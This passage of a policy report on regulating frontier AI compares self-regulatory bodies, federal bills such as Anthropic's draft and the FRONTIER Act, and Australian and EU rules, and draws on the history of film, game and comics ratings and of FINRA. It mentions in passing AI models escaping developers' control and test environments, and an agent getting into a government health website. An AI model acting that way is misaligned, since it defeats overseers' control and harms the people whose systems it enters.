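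The second stage of Hassabis's plan is a move from voluntary to compulsory testing. He writes that this "could quickly follow" once the tests worked, but it would also depend on Congress. Until then, outside testers would see a model only when its developer agreed to show it to them, which the Council on Foreign Relations notes is the case now. A president could threaten an uncooperative developer with export controls, but that would bring back the improvised government intervention that the plan is supposed to replace.

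### Is an AI developer enough like a stockbroker?

FINRA enforces rules that rest on decades of securities law. When its examiners suspect that a broker has taken a customer's money, they can trace the money, and everyone agrees that taking it was wrong. Examiners of AI models have much less to rely on. The Council on Foreign Relations says there is "no settled science" of testing frontier models. Models improve until a test can no longer distinguish between them, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can become outdated when the developer changes the model.

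Thomas replies that uncertainty is a reason to choose an SRO, since Congress would only have to create the body and could leave the technical details to people able to revise them. Google would start with procedures, which an auditor can check today. Hassabis would use the voluntary period to find out whether the tests work. The Council on Foreign Relations does not think the gaps justify delay either, but it wants people with no financial tie to AI companies to define "safe" and "tested."

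These are good reasons to begin, but the supervisor would need evidence to reject a weak test, and in the early years the developers would hold most of it. This is why the SEC's lack of technical skill matters. Reviewing an SRO's work still takes some experts, though fewer than doing the work. Thomas points out that FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and an AI SRO might have a dozen, which would make the industry easier to watch. He also admits that each of the dozen would have far more political influence than an ordinary broker.

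Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws a harsher lesson from finance, arguing that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas could accept most of this, because his design gives a public agency final authority over the SRO. The two would probably disagree about how much a private body should do before that agency steps in.

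Thomas concedes that, if a public agency has the last word anyway, Congress could in theory give it the job and let it pay high salaries, charge the industry for its costs and skip the slowest procedures. But he says Congress has never given one regulator all of these advantages, though it has repeatedly given them to SROs. Some regulators have some of them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and pays more than the ordinary civil-service scale, though nothing like $1 million a year.

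### The White House draft that stalled

President Trump had already backed away from one AI order before the administration considered an SRO. In May he was about to sign an order giving the government up to 90 days with powerful models before release. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, feared that the voluntary review could one day become compulsory. Sacks called Trump on the morning of the planned signing, and Trump dropped the order. In June he signed a weaker version with a 30-day limit. Hassabis then openly proposed making review compulsory.

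His plan was nevertheless well received at first. Kahn reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, Elon Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall", and even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Over the summer, officials circulated the draft order that preceded SAFA, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By 28 August the order had reportedly stalled (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*).

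*Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account of the opposition, relying on unnamed sources. It says Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Musk each spoke to Trump against the plan, which Zuckerberg and Huang also opposed in public. They worried about who would sit on the body and thought it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also preferred the administration's existing light-touch approach to AI. Trump did not agree to create the body, which frustrated some of his staff. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had often pushed for more scrutiny of AI.

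The three executives had commercial reasons to object, since Meta and xAI compete with the companies they were worried about and Nvidia sells chips to the whole industry. Their complaint still had some substance, because a supervisor can veto a rule that favours three companies only if it notices the favouritism, and those companies' engineers might have written the rule.

By mid-September the administration had become even less receptive. Trump said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president", and Sacks said existing product-liability and fraud laws were largely enough. Vice President JD Vance said the developers' requests for regulation felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse".

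The November elections slightly improved the prospects for a statute. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to have safety frameworks, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Senate Democrats will be at least four votes short of the 60 they need to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member voted.

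## The case for a public regulator or licensed outside verifiers

Under a supervised SRO, the developers' own body would still draft most rules, and the supervisor would have to work out what was missing. Some critics want a government agency to write the rules instead. Others want the government to license several private verifiers and let each developer hire one, much as companies hire accountants.

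In *Slippery slop*, former FTC chair Lina Khan thinks self-regulation mostly serves to keep government away. Her example is Meta, which began setting up its own oversight around 2018. Almost a decade later, she writes, jury trials revealed that the company had concealed evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers. She adds that America has regulated useful but dangerous industries before, including banking, pharmaceuticals and nuclear energy.

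Steele, writing for the Roosevelt Institute, allows self-regulation a narrow role, which could cover technical standards such as the jailbreak scale. An agency would decide when a developer has to withhold a model.

### An agency that could block a release

Anthropic at first asked only for transparency laws, because rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that this stage is over. He wants government to regulate frontier models like aeroplanes, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. The power would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

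An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, so the aircraft stays on the ground while the agency decides. OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation has the opposite default. It would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI could not block the model, and that the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore let dangerous models through under OpenAI's plan and delay harmless ones under an FAA-style plan.

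A public regulator that lacks experts can depend on the industry almost as heavily as a private body does, which also makes the FAA comparison less reassuring. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Boeing employees did so for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate to demand that Congress let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. They argue that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as the companies allow, and that the companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They also want compulsory independent evaluations before a developer deploys a model, even internally. They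 do not say which agency should set the standards or who should be able to stop a release. Private auditors could still do the testing under their plan.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) propose a new expert agency that would enforce testing rules, encourage competition and protect personal data. They object to the June export controls as another case of the government stretching laws written for other purposes, then settling the details in private negotiations.

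The June controls also show what can go wrong when officials have the power to stop a model. The legal website Just Security notes that nobody has explained why the government restricted Anthropic's models but not its competitors'. Some suspected a link to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. Amodei therefore wants safeguards against political favouritism. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a model, including how severe a flaw must be, and that Congress then write them into law.

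### What Anthropic's draft bill would do

In October Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill, and the company confirmed it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces the bill's ideas to Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy document published in June. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of Thomas's figure, and that have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The financial test exempts small firms, including any that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic accepts that a test based on capability may eventually have to replace the compute figure.

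Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer and its models periodically. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the 72 hours would run from the end of the assessment, so an evaluator that noticed such a risk early in a long review could wait until the review was over. The June framework gives developers 15 days to report incidents they discover themselves.

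The government could block a model only if the model threatened a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for an order to stop the model, and no other department or official could suspend one.

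The numbers come from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which uses 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage to define the kind of catastrophe that a large developer must plan for and write about. Anthropic's draft uses the same figures to limit when the government may act, and it also requires the danger to be imminent. An evaluator might find that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, while nobody is known to be planning an attack. The harm is foreseeable, but the developer's lawyers could argue that it is not imminent until somebody starts.

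The draft also seems narrower than some of the options in Anthropic's own framework. As reported, it allows a halt only for a coming catastrophe. One of the framework's options would let an agency seek a ban on a developer's next models if the developer had skipped its independent evaluation or hired an evaluator with a conflict of interest, either of which would be much easier to prove than a coming catastrophe.

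Commerce imposed the June controls by letter. Under Anthropic's draft bill, it would have had to persuade a judge, and it would probably have failed if Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 flaw is right. The company has therefore written a bill that would have protected it from its worst regulatory experience so far. Still, a hearing where both sides had to produce evidence would have been better than what happened. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the main bill in the House.

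### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The FRONTIER Act is a bill written by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Crowell & Moring summarise its main requirements as incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order, without first getting a judge's permission, to suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover development and use inside the company, which matters because several of the summer's escapes involved models that nobody outside had access to.

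After the elections Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would widen incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only those state laws that are less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

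Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed the most demanding plan, which would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter, as national banks do. A company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that her framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter.

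| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The model poses an imminent risk above the harm threshold | Private draft |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | In the House, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The system causes certain catastrophic incidents | Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote it in the new Congress |
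| National AI Charter Act | Federal officials, who must approve high-risk systems before release | The developer has not demonstrated that the system is safe | Published outline, no bill |

Only Jayapal's plan would put the burden of proof on the developer before release. Amodei's comparison with the FAA fits her proposed charter better than it fits his own company's bill, which would let a model go on sale unless the government convinces a court that disaster is imminent.

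### Australia's regulator and Europe's voluntary code

Australia's government acted after an OpenAI agent got into one of its health websites, an incident that it said the company had not adequately disclosed. The plan it announced on 10 November would impose six duties on frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country, as Piper Alderman set out. The companies would have to:

1. keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
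2. identify and manage serious risks;
3. allow independent evaluation of their models;
4. notify the government of incidents rapidly;
5. publish their safety and security frameworks;
6. keep up with new standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. The government has not yet decided which companies count as frontier developers, what independent evaluation involves or what "rapidly" means. It also has not said whether it could use a company's own incident report against it. A parliamentary committee recommended limits on such use, because a company that expects to be punished for reporting has a reason not to report. The duties do not include getting approval before release. Even if they did, Australia could bar a model from its own market but could do little about an agent that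 escaped from a server in California.

The European Union's AI Act, which is already in force, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act includes little detail on how to do this, which is instead set out in a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code with advice from companies, academics and campaigners.

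A developer must obey the Act whether or not it signs the voluntary code. One that signs can use the code to show that it complies, while one that refuses must convince the Commission by other means. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

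Leaving the code does not free a firm from the law, which solves the problem that firms can leave a voluntary body whenever they like. The code also sets a kind of safety limit, because signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. But each developer writes its own criteria, so a strict company may stop where a lenient one continues. The Commission can challenge lax criteria if its staff know enough to recognise them.

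### Verifiers that compete for developers' business

The September accord already includes hiring an outside auditor, but each company chooses whom to hire and what to ask. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that this leaves developers free to define their own oversight. Advocates of licensed verifiers want government to decide who is fit to do the work.

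The idea comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who set it out in a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets". Government would set the results it wanted, such as a tolerable level of risk, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the field would have to choose one and could switch later. The regulators would compete on price and the quality of their methods, and government would check whether they achieved the results. Amodei lists this as an alternative to testing by a public agency.

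Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes joining voluntary and offers legal protection as the reward. His scheme works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private verifiers that are technically competent and independent of the industry.
2. A developer that wants to take part picks a verifier and agrees to meet its published standards for safety and security.
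3. The verifier audits the developer once a year and certifies it if it passes.
4. While the certificate lasts, nobody can sue the developer in tort (the law of civil claims for injury or damage) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The commission reviews the verifiers from time to time and can withdraw a licence.

If a criminal used a certified model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal, but it could sue the developer only if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball defends this limit by comparing AI with the telephone network, whose owners do not compensate victims of telephone fraud. He also fears that without the limit, judges and juries with no knowledge of AI will set the first real safety standards through unusual individual cases.

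Anthropic disagrees about the reward, saying in its framework that compliance with federal rules should not give a developer any immunity from lawsuits. Ball himself suggests weaker versions of the protection, such as ending it at $500 million of property damage, or having a certificate create only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut.

Ball's protection covers misuse by others, but deliberately leaves developers liable when a model escapes from their own test environment and does damage. It would therefore not have helped OpenAI this summer, and the class action over Hugging Face would go ahead. This is fair to the victims, but it means the scheme offers developers little in return for dealing with the danger that has lately caused them the most trouble. The protection would also lose its appeal if courts decided that developers aren't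 liable for their customers' crimes anyway.

Competition among verifiers has advantages when nobody knows the best way to test a model. One verifier could send in human experts, another could use automated monitoring, and the commission could compare the results. A specialist verifier could write standards for open models, which would answer part of Gomez's complaint that the largest companies will design the rules around themselves.

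### Would developers choose the most lenient verifier?

Credit ratings are the standard warning against letting companies choose and pay the firms that assess them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the banks that turned mortgages into bonds also paid the agencies that rated those bonds. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. The ratings also had legal force, because regulations let many investors hold only highly rated debt. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities given the top rating that year were later downgraded.

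More competition among credit rating agencies did not make their ratings more reliable. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied corporate bonds over the years when Fitch, the third-largest agency, was taking business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. They found that the two larger agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default.

AI verifiers would face a similar temptation to be lenient. Developers would pay them for certificates that would be worth money in court. There would be perhaps a dozen developers to serve, so a verifier could lose a large share of its income by losing one client. Leniency might also go unnoticed for years because catastrophes are rare.

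Ball's answer is to give developers a reason to avoid verifiers with a reputation for being lax. If a lax verifier certifies a company whose model then causes a major harm, the commission can withdraw the verifier's licence, and all its other clients lose their protection from lawsuits too. But the commission might hesitate to do this if the three largest developers had all hired the same verifier, since it would expose them all to lawsuits at once. Ball also suggests making verifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and capping the proportion who have worked in the industry.

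Anthropic's framework has a more direct remedy, in which a government agency would rate the evaluators and, in the most important cases, assign one of the better ones to a developer at random. The industry could pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depended on a particular client. Random assignment would largely remove evaluators' reason to be lenient, but it would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want. In 2010 the Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would assign agencies to rate certain securities, but the final law ordered a study first, and the SEC never created the system.

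The draft bill may not go as far as the framework. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that developers could pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator would still know that it could lose next year's contract if it wrote a harsh report.

### What the states have passed

Most of the American law on frontier AI so far comes from the states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled what the companies were already doing became law. Amodei counts Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the modest ones and describes all three as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported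 all three.

California has also tried to build a market for verifiers. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, closely resembled Ball's plan. The state would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state. In June 2026 the two legislators announced that they were amending the bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Bauer-Kahan described the aim as "independent, verified auditors and known standards". Both bills have since become law.

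A register helps developers find a competent auditor, but they still need a reason to hire one, whether from a statute, an insurer or a customer. Congress could also end California's experiment early. Anthropic's draft would replace state rules on outside audits with federal ones, while Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would let states keep any rules stricter than its own.

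## How film and game ratings are enforced without law

In 2012 the FTC sent unaccompanied teenagers to buy tickets for R-rated films, and American cinemas turned away about three in four. No federal law required this. The cinemas were enforcing a private rating, even though each refusal could cost them a sale. If AI developers agreed on safety rules without a statute, they would likewise need somebody to enforce those rules for their models.

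Hollywood first regulated itself with a code that restricted what studios could film. In 1968 it replaced the code with the age-rating system it still uses.

### The Production Code

In *Mutual Film v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), the Supreme Court held that showing films was simply a business, which Ohio's guarantee of free speech did not protect. States and cities could therefore censor films before they were shown. Chicago already did, and as Illinois Courts recounts, other cities followed with many different standards, so a studio might have to cut the same film several ways. In 1922, with censorship bills before many state legislatures, the studios hired the postmaster general, Will Hays, to run a trade association and convince politicians that Hollywood could police itself.

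The association adopted the Production Code in 1930. The Code banned nudity and profanity, among many other things, and forbade films to make audiences sympathise with crime. Studios often ignored it for the next four years. A studio that disliked a ruling could appeal to a panel of producers from other studios, who had reason to be lenient because they might soon be appealing themselves.

In 1934 Catholic bishops organised a boycott of offensive films, and federal censorship began to look possible. The association opened a stricter office under Joseph Breen, moved appeals to its directors in New York, and set a fine of $25,000 for releasing a film without the office's seal. Breen's staff read scripts before filming began, when changes were still cheap, and then checked the finished film.

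The fine mattered less than losing access to cinemas. The five largest studios had agreed not to show films without a seal in their cinemas. In the mid-1940s they had stakes in only about 17% of American cinemas, but these included at least 70% of the first-run cinemas in cities of more than 100,000 people. An independent producer could still make a film without a seal, but would struggle to earn back its cost.

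Two Supreme Court decisions undid this arrangement. *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), an antitrust case, led the five studios to split from their cinemas over the next decade. *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952) gave films free-speech protection, so studios had less reason to fear state censors. The next year United Artists, which owned no cinemas, released the comedy *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal, and enough cinemas showed it to make it a hit. The Code survived until 1968, but with more and more exceptions.

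The Production Code is a weak example of enforcement by gatekeepers, because it was strictest when the studios owned the best cinemas and could punish outsiders themselves. It weakened once cinemas could decide independently which films to show.

### Age ratings since 1968

In April 1968 the Supreme Court struck down, as too vague, a Dallas ordinance that let a city board classify films as unsuitable for the young. On the same day, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the Court upheld a general law against supplying minors with harmful material, so a city with more carefully drafted rules might have won. In November the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), which represents the studios, announced a national rating system with cinema owners and film importers. The system would advise parents about films instead of approving or banning them.

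At first, twelve people rated films, four in New York and eight on the Pacific coast. A federal court found that they had no defined criteria and graded each film by their own reactions (*Motion Picture Association of America, Inc. v. Specter*, Judge Kraft, 1970). The raters are now parents, and the association keeps most of their names secret. A producer who dislikes a rating can cut the film and resubmit it, or appeal to a board drawn largely from studios and cinema companies, which can overturn the rating by a two-thirds vote.

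No law requires anyone to submit a film for a rating. The major studios have agreed to submit everything they release in cinemas, but independent producers can release films unrated. Many cinemas refuse to show films that are unrated or have the most restrictive rating, now NC-17. Some newspapers have refused to advertise these films, and some shops have refused to stock them. Studio contracts therefore often require directors to deliver a film that will be rated R or milder.

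The MPAA can use its ratings to change a film that it has no power to ban. In *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America*, Renold describes how Sam Peckinpah's *Straw Dogs* was cut on the MPAA's instructions just before its release.

Cinema owners have their own reasons to cooperate. They helped design the ratings, depend on the goodwill of local parents, and do not want every city to write its own rules. They also lose little by refusing a film when they have plenty of others to show.

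Home video weakened this pressure, because a film could make money without a cinema release. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) examined the twelve best-selling violent R-rated films released on disc in 2007 in both rated and unrated versions. The unrated versions outsold the rated ones by about eight to one on average. Some included scenes that the studio had cut to get a milder rating for cinemas, and advertisements used "totally unrated" as a selling point. The MPAA responded by requiring packaging and print advertisements to show the film's original rating, but it did not require studios to submit the unrated version for a rating.

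### Why courts rejected laws that adopted the ratings

Several governments tried to give the ratings legal force. Kenosha, Wisconsin, prohibited anyone under 18 from seeing a film the MPAA had rated R or X unless a parent, guardian or spouse came with them. In July 1970 a couple took their children and three of the children's friends to see *Woodstock*, which was rated R. The cinema turned the young people away because they had no birth certificates to show who their parents were, and the couple sued.

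In *Engdahl v. City of Kenosha, Wisconsin* (1970), Judge Reynolds suspended the ordinance until a full trial. The city admitted that it did not know what standards the MPAA used, if any. The city had its own standards, but applied them only when a citizen asked a city board to reclassify a film. This put the burden on the citizen, although the First Amendment required the censor to justify a restriction. The ordinance also failed to provide the almost immediate court review that such restrictions need.

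The *Specter* case concerned a Pennsylvania law that made it a crime to use a film's MPAA rating to advertise it as suitable for families and then show it with unsuitable material, such as a trailer for an adult film. The court found the law far too vague. It also objected that a cinema showing only unrated films could never break the law. If legal penalties apply only to products that carry a voluntary rating, producers and cinemas have a reason to avoid ratings.

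Minnesota tried the same approach with video games in 2006. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), a private body set up by the games industry, gives some games an M (Mature) or AO (Adults Only) rating. M means a game may be suitable for people aged 17 and over. The state proposed to fine anyone under 17 up to $25 for buying or renting a game with either rating.

In *Entertainment Software Ass'n v. Hatch* (2006), Chief Judge Rosenbaum blocked the law on two main grounds. First, games were protected speech, and the state had not proved that violent ones harmed children. Second, the state could not base a fine on the decision of a private body that did not answer to the public. Publishers could challenge a rating, but the state and parents could not. The state also had not shown that the ESRB's raters applied objective standards or that different panels reached consistent results.

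The state appealed and lost, but only on the first ground. In *Entertainment Software Ass'n v. Swanson*, Judge Wollman (2008) thought the state had substantial evidence of harm but not the near-certain proof that precedent required, and he expressly left the other issues undecided. The rulings against adopting private ratings therefore come from trial courts, and the Kenosha ruling was preliminary.

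Good private enforcement can also make a law harder to defend. When California restricted sales of violent games, Judge Consuelo Callahan of the federal appeals court named the improved ESRB ratings as one of the less restrictive ways to protect children, according to the Entertainment Software Association (2024), the industry's trade group. The Supreme Court also held the law unconstitutional in 2011, citing the FTC's findings on how well game shops enforced the ratings.

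These cases were decided largely on free speech grounds, so they do not rule out Congress adopting a private test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. But a court might still object if the test's criteria were secret and only developers could challenge it. SAFA's founders could avoid that problem by publishing the criteria and letting outsiders appeal.

### The FTC's undercover shoppers

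The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the FTC had decided it lacked the authority to regulate violent entertainment and had urged the industries to set up voluntary programmes. To test whether the programmes worked, the FTC ran eight rounds of undercover shopping between 2000 and 2012 and published the last results in 2013.

The FTC's shoppers were 13 to 16 years old. A parent drove each of them to a cinema or shop but stayed out of the transaction. The teenager then tried to buy a ticket to an R-rated film, a film on disc, a music CD with a label warning of explicit content, or an M-rated game. In 2009 the shoppers made 250 attempts for each type of product, across 49 states and Washington, D.C. The FTC counted R-rated discs and unrated versions of R-rated films as separate types. Shoppers had to confirm their purchases with receipts.

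The table shows the percentage of shoppers whom sellers refused, calculated from the purchase rates in the 2009 report and the FTC's announcements of the last two rounds, including FTC (2011).

| Year of survey | R-rated cinema tickets | R-rated films on disc | Labelled music CDs | M-rated games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 54 | – | 15 | 15 |
| 2001 | 52 | – | 10 | 22 |
| 2003 | 64 | 19 | 17 | 31 |
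| 2006 | 61 | 29 | 24 | 58 |
| 2008 | 65 | 53 | 44 | 80 |
| 2009 | 72 | 46 | 28 | 80 |
| 2010–11 | 67 | 62 | 36 | 87 |
| 2012 | 76 | 70 | 53 | 87 |

Some of the jump in 2008 may come from a change in method. Until then, the shoppers went to the nearest cinema or shop, but from 2008 the FTC distributed visits by market share, which gave the large chains more weight. This cannot explain why refusals for games almost quadrupled between 2000 and 2006.

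The FTC published each large chain's results by name, which probably improved compliance. The FTC (2008) reported that the cinema chain Kerasotes had sold tickets to 12 of 15 shoppers. A year later it sold a ticket to one of 15. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to plausibly be chance. The Entertainment Merchants Association, which represents retailers, says an early bad result led shops to revise their policies and retrain staff.

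### Why the game ratings worked best

Game ratings were enforced more strictly than film ratings even within a single retail chain, so stricter staff at game shops does not fully explain the difference. In 2012 Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy M-rated games, but sold R-rated discs to 51% of those who asked for them. Both ratings are meant to keep unaccompanied children under 17 from buying the product.

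The games industry had a better system than the film and music industries for getting shops to apply its ratings. By 2009, all eight large game retailers the FTC contacted had policies against selling M-rated games to children under 17, and at seven of them the till prompted the cashier to ask for identification. Most also belonged to an ESRB council that sent undercover shoppers to its members twice a year. Only three of the seven large disc retailers in the survey had a policy on R-rated or unrated films. The music industry was in a worse position because its warning label gave no recommended age for buyers.

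A prompt at the till was not enough by itself. Kmart also had one for labelled CDs, but in 2009 it refused CD buyers no more reliably than Borders, which had a policy but apparently no prompt.

The ESRB also fined publishers for offences such as aiming advertisements for M-rated games at teenagers or hiding content from the raters. The makers of the main consoles require games to have a rating, and they and most large shops have generally refused games rated AO.

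In 2005 a rating change nearly stopped the sale of a game. Players found a way to unlock a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, which the ESRB had rated M without knowing about the scene. The ESRB changed the rating to AO, and large retailers took the game, one of the best-selling in the country, off their shelves. The publisher lost about $25 million in returned copies and issued a version without the scene, which regained the M rating. This is the nearest equivalent in entertainment to withdrawing an AI model after outsiders discover a dangerous capability. But the publisher could easily remove the scene, and the shops had many other games to sell.

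The threat of legislation also pushed the industry to enforce ratings. The industry created the ESRB in 1994 after senators held hearings on violent games and threatened to regulate them. By 2006, courts had ruled against similar restrictions in Illinois, Michigan, California and Washington state, according to Rosenbaum. Retailers still could not be sure of winning the next case, and refusing sales to children helped them argue that a law was unnecessary.

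### How the Comics Code lost its distributors

Comic-book publishers adopted their own code in 1954, after Senate hearings on whether comics caused juvenile crime. Reviewers read each comic before printing and gave it a seal if it passed. The code ruled out vampires, werewolves and most other horror. No law required the seal, but many wholesalers would not supply newsagents with comics that lacked it. William Gaines, whose company EC was known for its horror comics, soon had to abandon nearly everything except *Mad*, which he turned into a magazine, a format the code did not cover.

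Dell, one of the largest publishers, never joined. The seal mattered only because wholesalers wanted reassurance, and they already trusted Dell enough to carry its Disney comics and other tame titles without it.

In 1971 Marvel published three issues of *The Amazing Spider-Man* without the Comics Code seal because their anti-drug story broke the Code's ban on any depiction of drugs. The issues sold well, and the publishers' association relaxed the Code. More sales later moved to specialist comic shops, whose distributors did not require the seal. Marvel left in 2001, and the Code ended in 2011, without a repeal or a defeat in court, when DC and Archie, the last large publishers using it, dropped the seal.

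### Who could refuse an unsafe AI model

Ratings mostly determine who may buy a product, and only occasionally whether it goes on sale. A cinema that refuses to admit a teenager to one film can often sell them a ticket to another, and the FTC told its shoppers to buy something else if they were refused. A company that refused to carry a leading AI model could lose far more money and might have no equivalent to offer. Even the best game shops sell some children games rated for older buyers, which is tolerable in a system meant to help parents, but a single mistaken release of a model that could help someone start an epidemic might be irreversible.

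Cloud providers are the closest equivalent to cinemas. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to other companies' models and could refuse any that lacked a safety certificate. They also have the expertise to examine models, as Amazon showed when its researchers found the flaw in Fable 5. But Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, and Google sells its own models from its own data centres, as the old studios showed their films in their own cinemas. If the three agreed to refuse a rival's model, the agreement could also be an illegal boycott under antitrust law.

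Large customers could ask for a certificate too. Many companies already require an independent security audit before they buy software, and a bank or hospital could extend this to AI. But these customers might still care little about harm to strangers.

Insurers have more reason to care about harm to third parties, because liability insurance pays the people a product harms. This is why nuclear insurers inspect power plants. But an insurer can also protect itself by refusing to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that uses them has little reason to inspect the developer. Developers also have little reason to follow an insurer's rules if they can legally operate without insurance.

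None of them could do much about an open model, or one that a developer uses only on its own computers. The games industry had a similar problem when sales moved to phones. In November 2009 the ESRB's website listed 75 rated mobile games, while Apple's store alone had offered nearly 12,000 games that June.

Better evidence would be a cloud provider dropping a popular model, or an insurer withdrawing cover, because the model had failed a safety test. The evidence would be stronger still if the developer then fixed the model instead of finding another provider. Outsiders could also copy the FTC's method by offering uncertified models to each cloud provider and publishing which providers accepted them. A written promise to refuse such models would be much weaker evidence. Borders had a policy against selling labelled CDs to children under 17, but in 2009 it sold them to 71% of the FTC's underage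 shoppers.

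## How securities brokers came under a private body with legal force

A firm that sells shares to the American public has to join FINRA, pay its fees and obey its rules, whereas a cinema can ignore a film rating without breaking any law. FINRA and its predecessors gained their power over firms in stages over about seventy years. Their record helps show whether legal force makes a private body stricter or only harder to replace.

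### From private clubs to compulsory membership

Twenty-four New York brokers agreed in 1792 to charge customers a minimum commission and to favour one another in their dealings. The New York Stock Exchange, which traces its origins to that agreement, was still a private club in the 1920s. It could fine, suspend or expel members under its own constitution, but it had no authority over brokers who traded elsewhere, and no federal agency checked whether it disciplined anyone.

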